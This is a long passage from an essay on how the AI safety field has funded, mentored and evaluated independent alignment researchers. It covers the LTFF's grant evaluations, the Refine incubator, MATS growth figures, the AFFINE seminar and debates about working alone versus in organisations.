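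The comparison may also be somewhat biased. People with a track record usually have a website, old posts or an audience, so a quick search is more likely to find what they did next. A newcomer who did equally good work but did not publicise it could end up among the six with very little information.

Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information about a grant's results as evidence of failure. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that several people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He put grants he could find little about in a separate category, which was fairer than counting them as failures but left more than a third of the money unevaluated.

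An evaluator can watch a video or check that a conference took place, but judging a piece of alignment research, such as a definition of abstraction, requires understanding it as well as finding it. The assessments that MIRI researchers were due to make of Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo's work would have been much better evidence of its quality than a search.

Two years was also a short time for theoretical work. An evaluator checking Wentworth's first grant after two years would have found many LessWrong posts but not the final form of the central theorem about natural latents.

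### What managers and critics said in 2024

In 2024 a forum user called Nicolae went through EA Funds' grants database and looked for results. Nicolae's post, *Review of past grants*, focuses on $100,000 that the LTFF gave a company in July 2022 for a video game explaining an AI safety problem. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. Nicolae also mentioned independent researchers whose proposals had not led to any published papers, but gave no names or numbers.

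Counting papers is a poor way to judge people who mostly published on forums, and by that standard Wentworth would have looked unsuccessful for years. But a critic may reasonably ask what a grantee has to show for the money. One commenter argued that hits-based giving allows for research that leads nowhere, but that grantees should rarely fail to make a product they were paid to make. When a project produces nothing, the commenter wanted evidence that the grantee had at least put in a reasonable amount of time. A fund manager replied that grantees whose projects failed generally seemed overworked, and believed the game's developer had put in the promised hours.

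Another critic thought that hits-based giving had created an environment where "nothing can be a mistake", because the managers expected most grants to fail. That attitude makes it hard for a fund to learn. However, the manager who had assessed the game called the grant bad in retrospect and probably would not make it again. Another commenter proposed that funders label their long shots in advance, so that nobody could excuse a failure by calling it a long shot afterwards.

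By then the fund's grantees had to submit a progress report every six months. One fund manager asked Nicolae for the list of disappointing grants to compare with these internal reports. The comparison could have shown how much a public search misses, but the managers did not say whether they made it.

Everyone in the discussion seemed to want more evaluation, and the obstacle was cost. The median LTFF grant was about $33,000, too small to justify weeks of investigation. Gooen suggested spending 2 to 8 per cent of the fund's budget on evaluating its grants. Another commenter proposed 2 per cent, or about $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year, which would pay a competent person for four to six months. In 2022–23 the fund gave $9.1 million, and 2 per cent of that would have been about $180,000.

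A cheaper proposal was to email each grantee their original application and ask how well they had met its aims, with random audits to encourage honesty. A sceptic didn't trust grantees who might want another grant to grade themselves, and preferred even a cursory check by an outsider. The sceptic had earlier written that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its grants' results, and learned of Sempere's evaluation only in the discussion.

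A manager said the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. The manager also thought the fund should evaluate its technical AI safety grants separately, perhaps by research area, which would have answered the question Sempere's table leaves open.

### Later evaluations

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, examined the LTFF two years after Sempere did. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and a use for more money. It knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. It recommended the fund, but criticised its slow responses and thought the fund needed fuller and better records of why it made grants.

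The evaluators spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. They assessed how the fund made decisions but did not establish what the grantees had achieved. They also acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited expertise, and limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up with evaluation in mind.

On leaving the chair in 2023, Bergal named seven public grantees as "great", which is the closest thing to a list of the fund's successes. They were Robert Miles, the alignment podcast AXRP, the prediction website Manifold Markets, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, David Krueger, Vanessa Kosoy and SERI MATS. Only Kosoy was an independent researcher with her own alignment agenda, and only Miles had a grant in Sempere's two rounds. The list is one manager's opinion and leaves out grants the fund kept private. But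 if it is roughly right, many of the fund's best grants went to people who explained alignment or trained others to work on it.

Few people have wanted to do this kind of evaluation regularly. Larks stopped writing the annual surveys of alignment research after the 2021 edition, saying they had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

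The LTFF is now closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Sempere evaluated 23 grants, less than 3 per cent of that number, and no public evaluation of results seems to have covered a larger share.

Caleb Parikh, the outgoing head of the LTFF, writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. The managers therefore decided not to pass the name on to the new team. Giving What We Can has also decided that its assessment of the LTFF does not apply to the successor. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can says it approached eight candidates for evaluation in this area in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available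 and ready.

The Transformative AI Fund will also practise hits-based giving. It has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It has agreed to an evaluation by Giving What We Can in early 2027.

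## Refine and other attempts to supply mentors and colleagues

Richard Möhn's remote writing group gave him company but not the mentor he wanted. Experienced researchers were scarce. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Adam Shimi wrote that the field needed more conceptual researchers like "John, Paul, Vanessa, Evan, Steve, and the others". Forum readers would have recognised these as John Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steve Byrnes.

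All five had their own research to do, so none could take on many newcomers. SERI MATS had only seven mentors for its first full cohort in the summer of 2022, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*.

A mentor also affects what a newcomer works on. In July 2022 Shimi, who had joined Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, argued on its website that none of the existing approaches would solve alignment alone and that the field needed many more people attacking it from different angles. But nearly every scheme for training conceptual researchers relied on existing researchers as mentors, and students absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem was. Shimi thought this made it hard for the students to explore a very different approach later.

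### How Refine worked

Refine was Shimi's attempt to help newcomers without steering them towards an existing agenda. He ran it at Conjecture from August to October 2022 with money from the LTFF. He called it a research incubator, after start-up incubators that help founders build their own companies. Participants got travel, housing and a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax. They did not have to work on Conjecture's research or stay with the company afterwards.

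Besides narrow mentoring and a lack of feedback, Shimi blamed mistaken ideas about what conceptual researchers need to know. Candidates and organisers often assumed researchers had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought a few key ideas from the literature were enough, that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that people could learn the relevant machine learning as they went.

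He therefore chose participants first for being "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for founders who keep trying new things when one fails. Unusual ideas and ways of seeing a problem came second, and knowledge of alignment third. He took five people: Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors, Paul Bricman, Chin Ze Shen and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose work on type theory the LTFF had funded in 2019. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

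Shimi was the only mentor. A PhD adviser usually supervises work on the adviser's own subject, but Shimi wanted to be a generalist who could see the merits and faults of almost any approach. Having a single mentor also saved the time of the few established conceptual researchers. Five of them, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes, agreed to look at some of the results at the end.

Before the programme began, participants discussed posts by five researchers who saw the problem differently. Shimi planned two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can gain knowledge about alignment. For the other ten weeks, each participant was to repeat a cycle:

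1. The participant thought of an idea and explored it.
2. Shimi and the participant discussed what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed.
3. If they saw no clear way to improve the idea, or it was not relevant enough, the participant wrote it up and started on a new one.
4. Otherwise, the participant went on to the questions that the discussion had raised.

An idea could be wrong and still useful if its failure taught people something about the problem. Shimi called this a productive mistake.

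Participants also had "blog post days", on which they wrote something for the public. Shimi reported in *Refine's First Blog Post Day* that the first came in mid-August, after a week of readings and exercises. *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* says that the next followed their first week of working on their own ideas and produced fewer posts, though Shimi thought that those who didn't finish one had still done interesting work while trying. By the third, one participant was trying out a research support role and did not write a post. Shimi left most of the work of explaining ideas to outsiders until October.

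He also worried about how constant judgement would affect people whose work might show no results for years. He decided to evaluate participants when he selected them and in a post-mortem, but to concentrate on helping them during the programme.

### Nought out of five

Participants wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Some were useful though they did not propose a new agenda, such as Chin's guide to technical AI safety for newcomers and review of a machine learning safety course. The response varied as much as it did for other authors. Linsefors's explanation of how to think about alignment drew 11 comments, while two of Bricman's posts on systems that optimise other systems drew none.

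Shimi had aimed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas, and by that standard he scored the programme zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth did not feel ready to work directly on alignment.

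All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had met many alignment researchers and become more productive, some at writing and others at developing ideas. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but other feedback was negative, and some participants had already worked in alignment before they arrived.

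In his post-mortem, Shimi traced the failure partly to recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong, so his applicants resembled one another and could not have included a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment at once, could stand the emotional and material strain of independent research, had their own ideas, and could change their minds after a mistake. Most participants did well on these criteria, but each needed work on at least one.

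Another problem was that much of the teaching time went to two of Shimi's own concepts and to comments on participants' ideas. In retrospect, he wished participants had started by looking for holes in existing accounts of alignment and surveying current research, because he would then have spent less effort translating their ideas into terms relevant to the problem. His focus on his own concepts slightly weakens the case for a generalist mentor, since he had a framework to pass on even though he had no technical agenda. With only one mentor, participants had no other framework to compare it with.

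Another researcher who later discussed Refine with Shimi thought it had gone better than Shimi believed. This researcher expected very few people to find a wholly new direction even in a perfectly run programme, and thought the most common success was a variation on an existing approach. Someone else in the discussion suggested asking established researchers whether participants were well on the way to new directions. Signs would include plenty of ideas, an ability to discard bad ones, and a willingness to face the hard parts of the problem. Both thought three months was too short.

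If each of Refine's five participants had a 10 per cent chance of developing a new agenda in three months, which seems generous, the chance that all five would fail was 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Refine's method worked. Wentworth, one of the researchers Shimi took as models, would also have failed the test after three months, because he spent about a year trying different things before his first grant.

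Shimi decided against running a second cohort, partly because hitting the original target would have taken more effort and he thought he was worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it. Other programmes had also grown. When he conceived Refine, he knew of no programme that people outside America could attend in person, and none spent much time on conceptual alignment. By November 2022 SERI MATS offered both, and its organisers seemed willing to adopt some of his ideas.

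He had also come to doubt that training new researchers was the right goal. It leaves the next generation to work out what would actually solve alignment, and he thought there might not be time for that. He planned to work on that question himself by studying how sciences make progress, and hardly anyone else was working on it. This is a good reason for Shimi to stop, but it doesn't apply to most others who train researchers, because they have no such plan to return to.

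### Teams and free lodging

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts newcomers into small teams to work on a research project. This gives them colleagues and some experience of finishing a project, but it did not solve Möhn's money problem in 2020. Shimi thought the early camps lacked detailed feedback from people with a broad view of the field. He helped with a later camp in which participants worked under researchers on existing agendas, and he thought it would therefore produce few new approaches.

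The EA Hotel reduced living costs instead. It opened in 2018 in Blackpool, an English seaside town, and gave people free lodging while they studied or worked on projects that effective altruists considered valuable. Residents could make savings or a small grant last much longer, and they had each other to talk to. But the hotel did not provide alignment researchers to supervise their work, and funders could learn little about the quality of someone's research from their stay there.

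The programmes therefore supplied rather different things:

| Programme | Money | Company | Supervision | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Not enough for Möhn in 2020 | A project team | Little at first, more later | Some, when applying elsewhere |
| EA Hotel | Free lodging | Other residents | None | Little |
| Refine | Stipend, travel and housing | Four other participants | One generalist mentor | Contacts with established researchers |
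| MATS | Stipend and housing | A large cohort | An established researcher | A mentor's reference and often a publication |

Some people have used one programme to get into another. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the public profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. Nine people had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and about 15 per cent of the MATS fellows in the data had done another fellowship first. The true figure may be higher, because people are less likely to list less prestigious programmes on their profiles.

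### The growth of MATS

MATS began with a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. The organisers of an introductory course had nominated its roughly five participants, including Ryan Kidd, now the co-executive director of MATS. Kidd described the pilot in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The programme later dropped SERI from its name, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

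MATS has grown, as its summer cohorts show. The later numbers of fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 5.7% |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS can now choose its mentors as well, since 115 people applied to mentor in 2025. For the people it admits, MATS has largely ended the shortage that Shimi and Möhn described. But applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so most people who want a mentor still don't get one through MATS.

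To make room for more people, the programme planned three cohorts in 2026 instead of two, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. Fellows in the autumn cohort were to receive $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Möhn had asked for the same monthly amount in 2019, but he had to pay his rent from it.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screening by a language model. MATS then used language models to score the applications and forwarded 804 to the mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of those applicants, and 126 got offers.

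For experimental research, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills. It multiplied that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant subject, so an applicant from such a subject could get at most 30 of the 50 points. This makes sense if mentors want someone who can start on an existing project right away. It is nearly the opposite of Refine's approach and penalises applicants for the outside knowledge that Wentworth had advised newcomers to bring in.

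Thirty-six of the 687 applicants interested in theory got an offer, or 5.2 per cent, not much below the 6.4 per cent for experimental research. People could apply to several tracks, so some of the 36 may have gone on to do other work. Mentors ranked a larger share of the applicants who reached them in theory than in the experimental track, but fewer than half of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with almost three quarters of the ranked experimental applicants. A shortage of places for theorists would explain this.

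Besides providing mentors, MATS employs research managers, who meet fellows regularly to help them plan their work, set priorities and stay motivated. These managers became more important when fellows entered a longer extension phase, in which mentors were less involved. A research manager does part of the job Shimi gave himself at Refine, but works alongside a mentor who knows the subject.

Fellows also value one another. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed 72 people from the first four programmes, just under half of all participants. Eighty-two per cent said that other fellows were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentors. Mentors who were less valuable usually had very little time or less mentoring experience. Almost two thirds of respondents met a research collaborator through the programme, which few people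 working alone at home would manage.

### Whether MATS replaced solitary grants

By January 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 80 per cent had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, some as independent researchers with grants from the LTFF or Coefficient Giving. MATS states on its website that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 work in the field. Clay also estimated about 80 per cent for alumni of all nine fellowships, but warned that the estimate was quick and used no formal definition of AI safety work.

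None of these figures shows how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship. MATS now admits about one applicant in twenty, and Kidd said applicants need some research output to have a realistic chance. Many of those it admits could probably have found a job or grant anyway.

The alumni survey is better evidence on whether MATS replaced solitary grants. Forty-nine per cent of respondents were working or interning on alignment, and another 29 per cent, or about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. That is a lot of independent researchers from one programme in about two years. The survey may overstate the share, since more than half of the alumni did not reply.

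Grants were also part of MATS. Its fellows are not employees, and another organisation pays their stipends. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows who wanted to stay for the four-month extension in 2024 generally had to get independent funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. They also needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan. Of the 50 fellows who applied, 36 were accepted. Kidd said about three quarters of fellows now go on to an extension, which usually lasts six months.

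MATS has replaced the solitary grant mainly as a way into the field, and funders still support people who have completed it. These applicants are easier to assess than a stranger with a proposal, because a fund manager can ask the mentor, read the fellow's writing and see what the fellow did in several months of full-time research. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. Respondents were probably more successful than the average alumnus, but their answers suggest that reputation mattered almost as much as training.

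Some people who became independent afterwards had not planned to. Near the end of the 2024 extension, almost all of the 16 fellows who answered a survey hoped to join an existing safety organisation, as a first or second choice. Of the 18 people who answered another survey about five months after the extension, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, and three had no paid position. MATS found no clear case of someone who had wanted a job at a leading AI company and got one. For some of them, a grant was a way to continue while they looked for something else, much as it had been for Adam Shimi during the pandemic.

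A few months with other researchers did not remove the difficulties of working alone. One respondent to the alumni survey said that independent research was "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and that the connections from MATS had made a huge difference. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found short grants too stressful to continue with.

Employers have also run short of experienced people. Kidd said safety organisations had money and wanted to hire, but new staff had to be good enough to justify the time spent managing them. Some managers at the leading companies were responsible for 10 to 20 people. Employers therefore looked for recruits who could soon lead others, and someone who had retrained for a few months often could not get a job despite the vacancies.

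### Programmes for theoretical researchers

MATS now trains mostly experimental researchers. Kidd calls people who turn theory into new lines of research "connectors", and those who develop existing lines through experiments "iterators". Most jobs are for iterators. In an online discussion, a defender of the programme acknowledged that the share of fellows with a strong talent for connecting ideas seemed to have fallen, but thought their number had generally risen as cohorts grew.

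Oliver Habryka was much more critical in the same discussion. He thought the typical participant had become worse with each recent cohort, and that about half of participants could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The programme's defender said this was wrong, citing rising coding test scores and better ratings from mentors. Habryka replied that this might only show that more of the mentors wanted people with machine learning skills.

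They were partly measuring different things. A person can get better at running experiments without getting better at choosing which ones matter. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought the later cohort had fewer very weak members but also fewer outstanding ones. If a handful of people produce most of the important ideas, a higher average would not make up for losing them.

A mentor in the discussion said that fellows had good reason to choose modest projects because they needed something to show employers after three months, even if the mentor would have preferred them to spend the time thinking. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, producing only some blog posts, and had recently picked fellows who would be happy to do the same. An applicant with no technical background had looked for mentors like that and found very few.

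Alex Altair, an independent researcher, set up Dovetail, a newer and much smaller team for theoretical work. He had to choose among applicants himself, and told Transformer that he had to vet a stranger from the internet, whereas with someone he already knew "it's just so much easier". The LTFF's managers had the same problem in 2019. A small team can give a theorist a few close colleagues, but its founder has even less time than a grant committee to assess an unknown applicant.

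In 2026 the AFFINE seminar tried to depend less on mentors. It brought 30 people together for a month to think about the basic difficulties of alignment and did not require them to produce anything. The organisers thought that status and funding favoured work with quick, visible results, which pushed newcomers into borrowing a framework from another science before anyone knew whether it fitted. They also expected AI systems to become much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding the right ones, so they wanted to train people to do the latter.

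They believed there were too few good mentors for a one-to-one scheme, and that close guidance discouraged people from finding their own direction. Nineteen mentors, including Vanessa Kosoy and Refine's Linda Linsefors, gave talks or advice for at least part of the time. But participants did most of the teaching, which also made them rethink the topics they taught. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them.

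At first, participants did not believe that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory and that nobody expected significant headway in a month.

A month later, participants rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. Refine's participants had been just as enthusiastic, but Shimi judged the programme a failure because their research missed the target he had set. AFFINE's organisers set no such target, and said they could not measure what they cared about most, how freely people had learned to think. The ratings are good evidence that the seminar supplied company, but it will take years to see whether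 it helped anyone find a new approach. The organisers hope to hold another seminar as early as the end of 2026, and also plan a fellowship for people who need longer than a month.

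## The disagreement over long-term independent work

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) disagreed about whether anyone should work alone for years. When the fund answered questions on the EA Forum in December 2020, one person worried that grantees who got no further support would turn to safer work at a university or an established organisation. Adam Gleave replied for the fund, and Asya Bergal and Linda Linsefors joined the discussion. Linsefors, who later took part in Refine, was not a fund manager.

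Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently. He was open to funding it, but wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant well. He was happier with bridge funding, which supports someone until an organisation or graduate programme takes them on. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time, so a candidate who might turn out very good or very bad often gets no offer. After a year on a grant, that person has a portfolio to show employers.

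Linsefors answered that there were not enough jobs, and that every entry-level post in AI safety was very competitive, so a rejection was not a strong sign that the applicant would have done badly. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason for being excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed, saying he often saw AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have got in a few years earlier.

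Gleave and Linsefors drew different conclusions from the shortage. Gleave wanted to help organisations grow faster, and was hesitant about having a large fraction of researchers work alone for long. Linsefors did not expect organisations to keep up with the field. She also thought too much competition was unhealthy because people start optimising for whatever advances their careers. She and others were experimenting with looser groups, held together by personal connections instead of employment. Gleave said flourishing communities of independent researchers would make him more enthusiastic about independent work. For the moment, he thought working alone was much worse than a job, especially for anyone who might want a conventional career later.

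Linsefors also claimed to have "proof of concept". She argued that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She said an organisation is in a way just a crystallised collaboration of people who used to be independent.

This is true of the earliest founders, since they had nobody to mentor them. But it includes only those who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried to start something alone and gave up. Later founders also had more help. In a discussion of how the field could get more senior researchers, one commenter pointed out that former staff of existing organisations had founded Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center.

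More usefully, Linsefors mentioned that a PhD student working on AI safety in an ordinary department is also a sort of independent researcher, with a supervisor who may know nothing about alignment. Some of the founders may also have had research training and lacked only a mentor in alignment.

In the same session, the managers were also asked what they would do with $1 billion. Habryka guessed that he would find the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million, enough to build an "exoskeleton" around them. He might spend another $100 million over ten years on expanding LessWrong and the EA Forum and paying researchers who worked mainly there, with peer evaluation to keep them accountable. Another manager would have given organisations with trustworthy leaders as much as they could plausibly use in the next ten years. Habryka's plan starts with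 individuals, but with $10 million and a support staff, each would be running a small organisation.

### What people lose without a supervisor

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, described an apparent paradox that seems to imply hardly anyone should try independent research. An independent researcher needs a good agenda, but people who can write one are often attractive to existing organisations, and people who can't will probably not do very good research alone.

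Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student who had done independent research on the side for about a year, thought there were many exceptions. He said some agendas, such as Wentworth's, don't fit into any existing group. Other people want to work part-time or live in a particular place, have a doctorate to finish, or are waiting for a suitable job to open.

Hobbhahn was less optimistic about how a typical project goes. He guessed, without having counted cases, that someone writes a plausible proposal, gets a grant and makes some progress, then runs into obstacles and repeatedly reduces the scope to a small part of the original question. When the money is nearly gone, they write up what they have, get some friendly comments, feel dissatisfied and move on to something else. Möhn's project on overseer failures went much the same way.

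A competent person with a sensible idea could easily end up there. In most jobs, a supervisor would say early on that the question was too big, or that a line of work had had enough time. Much of Hobbhahn's advice consists of ways to get the same service elsewhere:

- Write two or three pages on the project's goal, its planned steps and how the result would help, and show them to a more senior researcher before starting.
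- Look for collaborators, even if that only means a short call once a month.
- Commit from the beginning to publishing an answer, including a negative one.
- Ask from time to time whether exploring further would change the decision about the project, and drop it if the answer is no.

The independent researcher has to arrange all of this, and newcomers, who need a senior person's opinion most, usually know the fewest senior people.

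Several people who tried working independently described the same difficulty. One had studied for nine months and then worked alone in London for a few more. Without feedback from anyone experienced, they improved their ideas slowly and found it hard to know whether to persist with one or try another. Another thought they would be much more effective in a group, if only because colleagues could share the routine coding and point out mistakes. A reader of Hobbhahn's post had tried to do something entirely original at once, before they knew enough to tell what was new or what was likely to be difficult. They became discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

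These accounts support Gleave's view for beginners but offer little evidence about experienced researchers. Gleave called it a hunch that most independent researchers would produce more at an organisation. He knew some fellow managers believed the opposite, and wanted someone to investigate, for example by collecting case studies of the most impressive breakthroughs. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment.

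### Pressure from employers and funders

The managers who disagreed with Gleave pointed to bad incentives in universities and companies. Their argument depends on employers affecting what researchers choose to study, and there is some evidence that AI companies do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that many policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and people avoided projects they expected the reviewers to block. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, had felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this had probably changed since.

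A more serious worry is that alignment researchers at these companies end up making AI more capable. *What just happened?*, an essay about the alignment community, argues that the boundary between alignment and capabilities work gradually eroded, partly because an extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public kept the community from agreeing openly on who was reasoning in bad faith.

A researcher without an employer has one less reason to keep quiet, but still depends on a funder. The LTFF's managers relied on references from a fairly small circle, so a grantee who annoyed people in it could hurt their chances of another grant. A grantee who must reapply within a year also has good reason to pick a project that will show results by then. The argument about incentives is therefore a good reason to avoid some employers, but a weak one for working alone. A small non-profit group with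 patient donors might offer more freedom than a series of short grants.

### Whether independence produces different ideas

Wentworth and Shimi both wanted more people to try new approaches. People in one organisation tend to think alike, so a donor who funds separate individuals should get a wider range of ideas. Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes fit this argument well, since each developed an agenda that no large organisation was pursuing.

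Variety also has drawbacks. Independent researchers often invent their own terminology, which puts off readers, as Kosoy found, and makes it hard to notice when two of them are working on the same problem.

Gleave later founded FAR.AI, originally the Fund for Alignment Research, which tried to keep the variety of independent research while reducing the isolation. Its premise was that the field pursued a few agendas at scale, while single people and teams of two or three worked on many others. The large organisations had sensible reasons for concentrating on their own ideas, but good ideas elsewhere went undeveloped. FAR.AI hired engineers, junior researchers and writers to work on projects led by outsiders, so an outside researcher could keep an agenda without doing all the work on it. It planned to invest more in the projects that succeeded. One early project looked for ways to defeat superhuman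 game-playing systems like AlphaGo.

### Too few jobs

The shortage of jobs is the best-supported argument for funding independent work, at least in the early 2020s. Soon after FTX collapsed, a researcher at FAR.AI called independent work the default path for people who wanted to stay in the field but could not get a full-time position. The researcher doubted that most of them would do well, and especially that they would become good senior researchers without working alongside experienced ones.

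Grants did not solve the problem for beginners. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* points out that anyone good enough to win one had already spent a long time studying.

By the time he wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs*, shortly after founding the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn had become more sceptical of independent research and called it a temporary solution for a small subset of people. He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and in his experience women were less willing than men. He also thought that two to twenty times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them. The low figure covered people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job, and the high figure covered those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn had no solid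 method for these estimates, which he based on his impressions of hiring rounds and training programmes, and he said he was biased.

Hobbhahn's remedy was to start more organisations, beginning with groups of two to five people. A group could work together for half a year on independent funding, and disband if its members did not get on or find a good agenda. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including salaries, computing and office space. The groups could begin by repeating or extending other people's research. Linsefors had said something similar about organisations growing out of collaborations, although Hobbhahn used the idea to argue against working alone.

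Another reason to keep such periods short was their effect on the grantee's career and income. The researcher at FAR.AI pointed out that even a mediocre PhD ends with a title, whereas two years of independent research without much output look bad on a CV. One independent researcher felt they had definitely sacrificed income and career prospects, and continued mainly out of a sense of duty.

Another participant was less pessimistic about the alternatives. Grants for independent alignment research were still easier to get than places in many PhD programs, which might accept fewer than one in ten applicants. This person feared that if the grants ran out, people would join the big AI companies even when that was not the best choice for them.

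A bridge grant works only if there is a job at the end of it. By 2026 organisations were hiring, but they mostly wanted people who could soon manage others, and management is hard to learn alone. Some people have left organisations to work independently. One researcher who left MIRI at the beginning of 2026 was working independently that year while waiting for an answer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone like that already has contacts and experience, so Gleave's worries about structure and mentoring apply much less.

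### The average and the best

A later LessWrong essay urged donors to back talented individuals, as the economist Tyler Cowen does through the grant programme Emergent Ventures. One reader had given several thousand dollars each to friends who were short of money while doing important work, and said a strong majority later won large grants or contracts. Another reader thought most donors would find it much harder to pick exceptional people than to find a reasonably good organisation.

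Someone then raised the common belief that most alignment researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation. Another commenter disagreed, saying most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organisations. This commenter admitted that many independent researchers make no progress, and that organisations get more reliable output from whoever they hire, but thought much of that output did more harm than good because people who got stuck on hard problems drifted into ordinary machine learning engineering.

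Both claims can be true. Suppose 100 people work in organisations and each produces research worth 10 units. Of another 100 who work alone, 90 produce nothing, nine produce 20 units each, and one produces 300. Those working alone average 4.8 units, and nine out of ten of them would have done better in an organisation, but they also produce the ten best pieces of research.

A donor who wants the most research for the money should look at that average, which includes the rare successes. As with hits-based giving generally, the answer depends almost entirely on the value of one exceptional result. If the best result were worth 1,000 units instead of 300, the average for lone researchers would rise to 11.8 and they would be the better investment. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of the best result's real value.

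The commenter's examples also weaken the case for solitary work. They counted Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center among the very small organisations, describing them as teams of three or four people. A researcher on such a team has colleagues who read drafts and notice when a project has stalled. If small teams produced most of the best work, Gleave could accept the commenter's claim without changing his mind.

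Hobbhahn responded to a different argument from exceptional results, that a few people do nearly all the important work and already have jobs, so the rest don't matter. He said that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance and that the best researchers achieve more with a team. The argument could also justify stopping at any number, since a few people would still do most of the important work in a field of 10,000. These are good reasons to let more people try alignment research, but they don't show that people should do it alone.

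### Where successful independents go

Comparisons between independent and employed researchers are also unreliable because people move between the groups. Byrnes now has an employer, Kosoy leads a research group and Alex Altair has a team. Hobbhahn took six months away from his PhD to work on AI safety full time, and then founded Apollo Research. Anyone who judged independent research only by the people doing it today would miss much of its success, and might credit that success to organisations.

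People who fail also leave, so the error can go in either direction. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who start out alone, 20 do excellent work. Fifteen of those 20 then take jobs or found organisations, and 50 of the other 80 give up. Five of the 35 who remain are excellent, or one in seven. If 70 of the 80 give up instead, five of the 15 who remain are excellent, or one in three. In both cases, one in five of the people who started alone did excellent work.

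Organisations benefit from the same movement because they prefer to hire people who have already done good work. Their staff would therefore look better than the independents even if the organisations added nothing. A fair comparison would follow everyone who got a first grant in a given year, including those who left, and record what each produced before and after changing jobs. It would still need a similar group who went straight into organisations. Sempere's evaluation followed complete grant rounds, but they included very few alignment researchers.

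### Working with AI assistants

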